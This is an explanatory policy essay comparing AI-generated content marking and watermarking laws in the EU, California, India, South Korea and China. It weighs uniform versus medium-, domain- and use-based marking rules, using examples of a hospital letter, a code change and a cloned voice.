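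California's law started with an exemption for providers with up to a million monthly users. Eight weeks later, Senate Bill 1000 removed it with immediate effect, according to CalMatters (2026). Any provider whose generator is publicly accessible in the state must now hide its name, the system's version, the date and time, and a unique identifier in images, audio and video, as far as technically feasible. It must also offer a free checking tool, but may send users to another company's, which should help a three-person firm. Legislators had already removed "text" from the act's duties but left it in the definition of generative AI, according to LexBlog.

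In February 2026, India's government gave intermediaries ten days to comply with its rules, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Mondaq reports that the rules exclude material such as text-only content, routine good-faith edits and document preparation. South Korea lets companies choose how to disclose AI-generated material in most cases. Deepfakes need a clear label, but CEPA reports that other material can carry a watermark, a pop-up or an in-app notice.

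In the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of one of the EU Code's working groups describe the European rules as "aligned" with California's. That is roughly right for pictures, where a provider could probably satisfy the EU, California and China with a content credential that names the company and numbers the file, plus a watermark in case the credential is lost. However, only the EU's rule leads companies to watermark text by hiding a pattern in the words.

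### Four designs

Lawmakers can set the scope of a marking rule in four ways. Under uniform marking, providers mark everything their systems generate. Marking by medium covers images, audio and video but not text. Marking by domain sets lighter duties for fields such as medicine or programming. Marking by use applies only when somebody publishes the content or means it to pass as real.

Most existing rules combine these approaches. The EU requires marking in general, exempts source code, and requires deployers to add visible labels for certain uses. India's rule depends on both medium and use, so it leaves out cartoons because they don't pass as real. California's rule depends on medium, but when the act took effect it also exempted services that offer only games, films or television and no user-generated content, according to TechInformed.

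### The case for one rule

A uniform rule is the easiest to enforce. A regulator can send a chatbot 100 prompts of any kind, run the provider's detector on the answers and count the misses. If the rule depended on how the text was used, the provider could reply that the test answers needed no mark because nobody had published them.

Exceptions also give people a reason to misdescribe what they are doing. Suppose a chatbot lets users turn off the watermark for internal documents, and 300 of every 1,000 users plan to publish their text. If a fifth of those 300 turn it off anyway, 60 unmarked texts will reach the public, most of them from people who wanted to hide their use of AI. California's legislators expected something similar. They postponed the act's duties for systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people, but banned providers from falsely claiming that status.

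Providers usually can't check what users tell them, and they often can't see where a text will end up. Masnick doubts Anthropic's statement that it has no durable way to limit its watermark to the EU, since websites routinely block visitors by location, but a customer's location doesn't show where the text will appear. Under the Commission's guidelines, foreign providers that don't offer their systems in the EU don't have to mark output merely because some of it unforeseeably turns up there. Anthropic and OpenAI can't rely on this exemption because they sell Claude and ChatGPT in the EU.

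A company that builds a chatbot for one purpose knows much more about how it is used than the model's developer does. That is a good argument for OpenAI's decision to let API customers turn on the watermark themselves.

Uniform marking also does less damage than one might expect when the watermark is distortion-free, because the mark leaves syntax and drug names largely intact without anyone having to define "code" or "medicine". This works only if the law leaves the detection rate open, since most of the damage in the medical tests came from requiring near-certain detection. A uniform duty to mark is therefore much easier to defend than a uniform detection rate, which Article 50 doesn't set.

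### The case for different rules

The benefits of marking vary more by medium than the costs do. Marks in images usually survive editing, while moderate rewording defeats most marks in text. A provider that puts the same effort into both gets much less accountability from the text.

The European Commission accepts that a marking method can cost too much for a small gain in transparency, but it applies this idea narrowly. A business system needs no marks if its output is strictly technical, only a defined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it, and safeguards prevent it from leaking. The Commission considers cost separately from technical feasibility, which it treats as the same for every provider, so a small budget doesn't make a method technically infeasible.

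Medium is the only possible dividing line that a provider can always identify. A provider can tell whether its software has produced a sound file or a paragraph, but it has to guess whether the paragraph is medical or whether somebody will publish it.

In her article for CEPA, Anda Bologa explains why the medium should matter. A fake recording of a politician, a cloned voice that authorises a bank transfer or an invented photograph misleads people because they believe the event happened. A mark showing that the recording or image is artificial corrects that belief, whereas a mark in a text shows only that a model was probably involved. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) starts from the same point, that recordings and images can be "powerful evidence of the truth".

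Masnick doubts that even media need marks. He thinks the deepfake threat never really materialised, because people have correctly called out most AI-altered content. He also thinks the larger problem is people who are caught behaving badly on genuine video and then blame a deepfake. That is a reason to add provenance records to genuine recordings, which California will also require. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 to embed by default the maker's name, the device and the time, none of which names the owner.

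A stronger objection to leaving text out is that text can deceive in bulk. Suppose a planning office receives 5,000 letters against a new factory, all from invented residents. The number of letters misleads the office, even if no single letter looks like proof of anything. If the letters came from a model that marks its output, a detector that catches 80% of them would flag about 4,000. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag only about 50 of 5,000 human letters. Even if the organisers changed enough words to cut detection to 17%, the office would see about 850 flags and know that something was wrong.

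Text marks are much better evidence about a large batch of text than about a single essay or letter. A rule that covers only media would lose that evidence. How much it would lose depends on how many campaigns use the big commercial chatbots, because organisers could avoid detection by using an open-weight model without a mark.

### The Commission's study of text marking

In May 2026 the Commission published *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), which recommends different marking methods for different uses of text. Puccetti, an independent expert, based his ratings on existing research and his own judgement, not on new tests. The Commission doesn't necessarily share his views.

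| Method | Computing cost | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Limited | Mild |
| Mark in the model's weights | Moderate | Mild |
| Signed metadata | Negligible | None |
| Logging | Moderate | None |
| Detector that judges style | Limited | None |

Puccetti rates each method's cost by comparing it with running a text through the model once. "Limited" means less computation than that, and "moderate" means about as much. At the April 2025 list prices he cites, running a text through a large model cost about 29% as much as generating it, so even a detector that needs the whole model costs less to run than generating the text. But that comparison covers one check of one generated text, and a platform that scanned every post would also pay to check many texts that no model had written.

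"Mild" means that human readers can't perceive the effect. That is a poor standard for medicine, where most readers would miss an error that could harm a patient. Puccetti proposes that providers report how much marking changes a text's average likelihood under the model, but that measure has the same weakness as perplexity.

Puccetti finds that each method comes close to meeting some of the Act's requirements, but none meets them all. Marks that survive editing are open to forgery, since somebody can change what a text claims and leave the mark in place. Signed metadata is almost impossible to forge but easy to delete. Combining the two doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can delete the metadata and then rewrite the watermarked text. Souverain's *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) also found that no text watermark met all four requirements. Souverain recommends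 more research on marks inside the model itself. Puccetti rates these as less effective than ordinary watermarks and suggests them mainly for open-weight models.

For general chatbots, Puccetti recommends metadata and watermarks, with logs and style detectors as possible extras. A customer service bot for a single product could use a watermark and perhaps a style detector, without the expense of a log. Sensitive documents, such as medical reports, should carry signed metadata.

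He chose these methods by how well they detect AI text, survive editing and resist forgery, without considering computing cost or text quality. He prefers metadata for medical reports because it is the most reliable method, which would be reason enough even without the risk of wrong drug names. The Code of Practice is stricter because it also requires a watermark.

### A hospital note, a code change and a cloned voice

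The table shows what each design would require in three cases.

| Design | Hospital note | Code change | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Watermark, plus a credential if it is a PDF | Watermark in the code and the explanation | Watermark and credential |
| By medium | Nothing | Nothing | Watermark and credential |
| By domain | Credential only | Nothing for the code; watermark in the explanation | Watermark and credential |
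| By use | Nothing, unless somebody publishes it | Nothing, unless the project is public | Watermark and credential, if the provider knows the use |

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a letter to the patient's family doctor. Under the Commission's guidelines, the transcript needs no mark, but the letter probably does because it summarises the conversation. The exemption for internal technical output doesn't apply, because the letter leaves the hospital. The guidelines also exclude a model's chain of thought, which fits the finding that marking only the final answer avoids nearly all the damage to medical reasoning.

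Marking rules for hospital letters work best when they are set by domain. A family doctor who receives a letter drafted with an AI tool already knows that it came from the hospital. She needs to know whether a physician checked the dose, which a watermark can't show. A signed credential could name the tool and, if the hospital added it, the physician who approved the letter, without changing the text. The credential would be lost if she copied the text into her own records, but the hospital's log would still show what the tool had drafted.

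A provider can apply a lighter rule only if it knows that its product is medical, as with a tool sold to hospitals. If a physician pasted her notes into an ordinary chatbot to draft a letter to a patient, the provider could not reliably tell that the use was medical. A rule based on use would require nothing, because nobody publishes the letter, and the patient might never learn that a model had drafted it.

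Suppose a programmer at the heat pump company asks an AI agent to fix a bug in the software that controls the pumps. The agent changes forty lines, adds comments and writes a few paragraphs explaining the change to colleagues. The EU's exclusion covers the code and can cover comments that form an integral part of it. The law firm William Fry warns that the exclusion doesn't extend to separate documentation or explanations, and that the exact boundary is uncertain.

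If the code stays inside the company, only a few professionals will read the explanation, which is roughly what the exemption for internal technical output requires. But that exemption excludes public and consumer-facing systems, so a coding assistant that anyone can subscribe to probably doesn't qualify. The company may also publish the project later, which would make the explanation public. If the marking requirement depended on use, the provider would have to track what happened to the project, so marking the explanation every time is simpler.

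Marking the code would achieve very little, since a detector did barely better than chance on short programs. Git, the program most teams use to track changes, already keeps a better record. It stores the author, the date and a hash of the previous version with every change, which makes the history hard to alter unnoticed. If forty lines of code made a pump overheat, an investigator would want to know who approved them. An agent could add its name to the Git record with almost no effort, though a programmer who wanted to hide its involvement could leave the name out.

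Cloned voices are the easiest case to agree on. Suppose that three days before a local election, a voice clone spreads in which a candidate for mayor seems to admit that she plans to close a factory. The European Commission lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that need a mark, and Garina expects voice clones to count as deepfakes. The other four jurisdictions' rules also cover such a recording.

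Whether the mark helps depends mostly on what happens after the service creates the recording. A neural codec could destroy the watermark, or the forger could use an open voice model that adds none. Even if the mark survives, it helps voters only if somebody checks for it in time. Platforms in China already have to check the metadata of uploads, and from January 2027 large platforms in California will have to detect standard provenance data. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

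A rule limited to published content would miss the cloned voice that Bologa describes, which is used to authorise a bank transfer over the phone. Extending the rule to content meant to pass as real would cover the call, but only the fraudster knows how the voice will be used. The provider's duty therefore has to apply to every cloned voice. Rules based on use work better for deployers, who know why they made a recording. The AI Act's labelling duty already takes this approach.

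Even a duty to mark every cloned voice may need exceptions. Someone who has lost her voice to an illness can speak through a clone of it, and the result may sound exactly like a forgery. The EU exempts such speech when it only conveys what she wants to say. California instead postpones the duty for assistive systems, and from 2029 the hidden mark must show whether a system is designed mainly as assistive technology. California's approach seems better, because a forger who got hold of an assistive tool could no longer use it to make unmarked audio.
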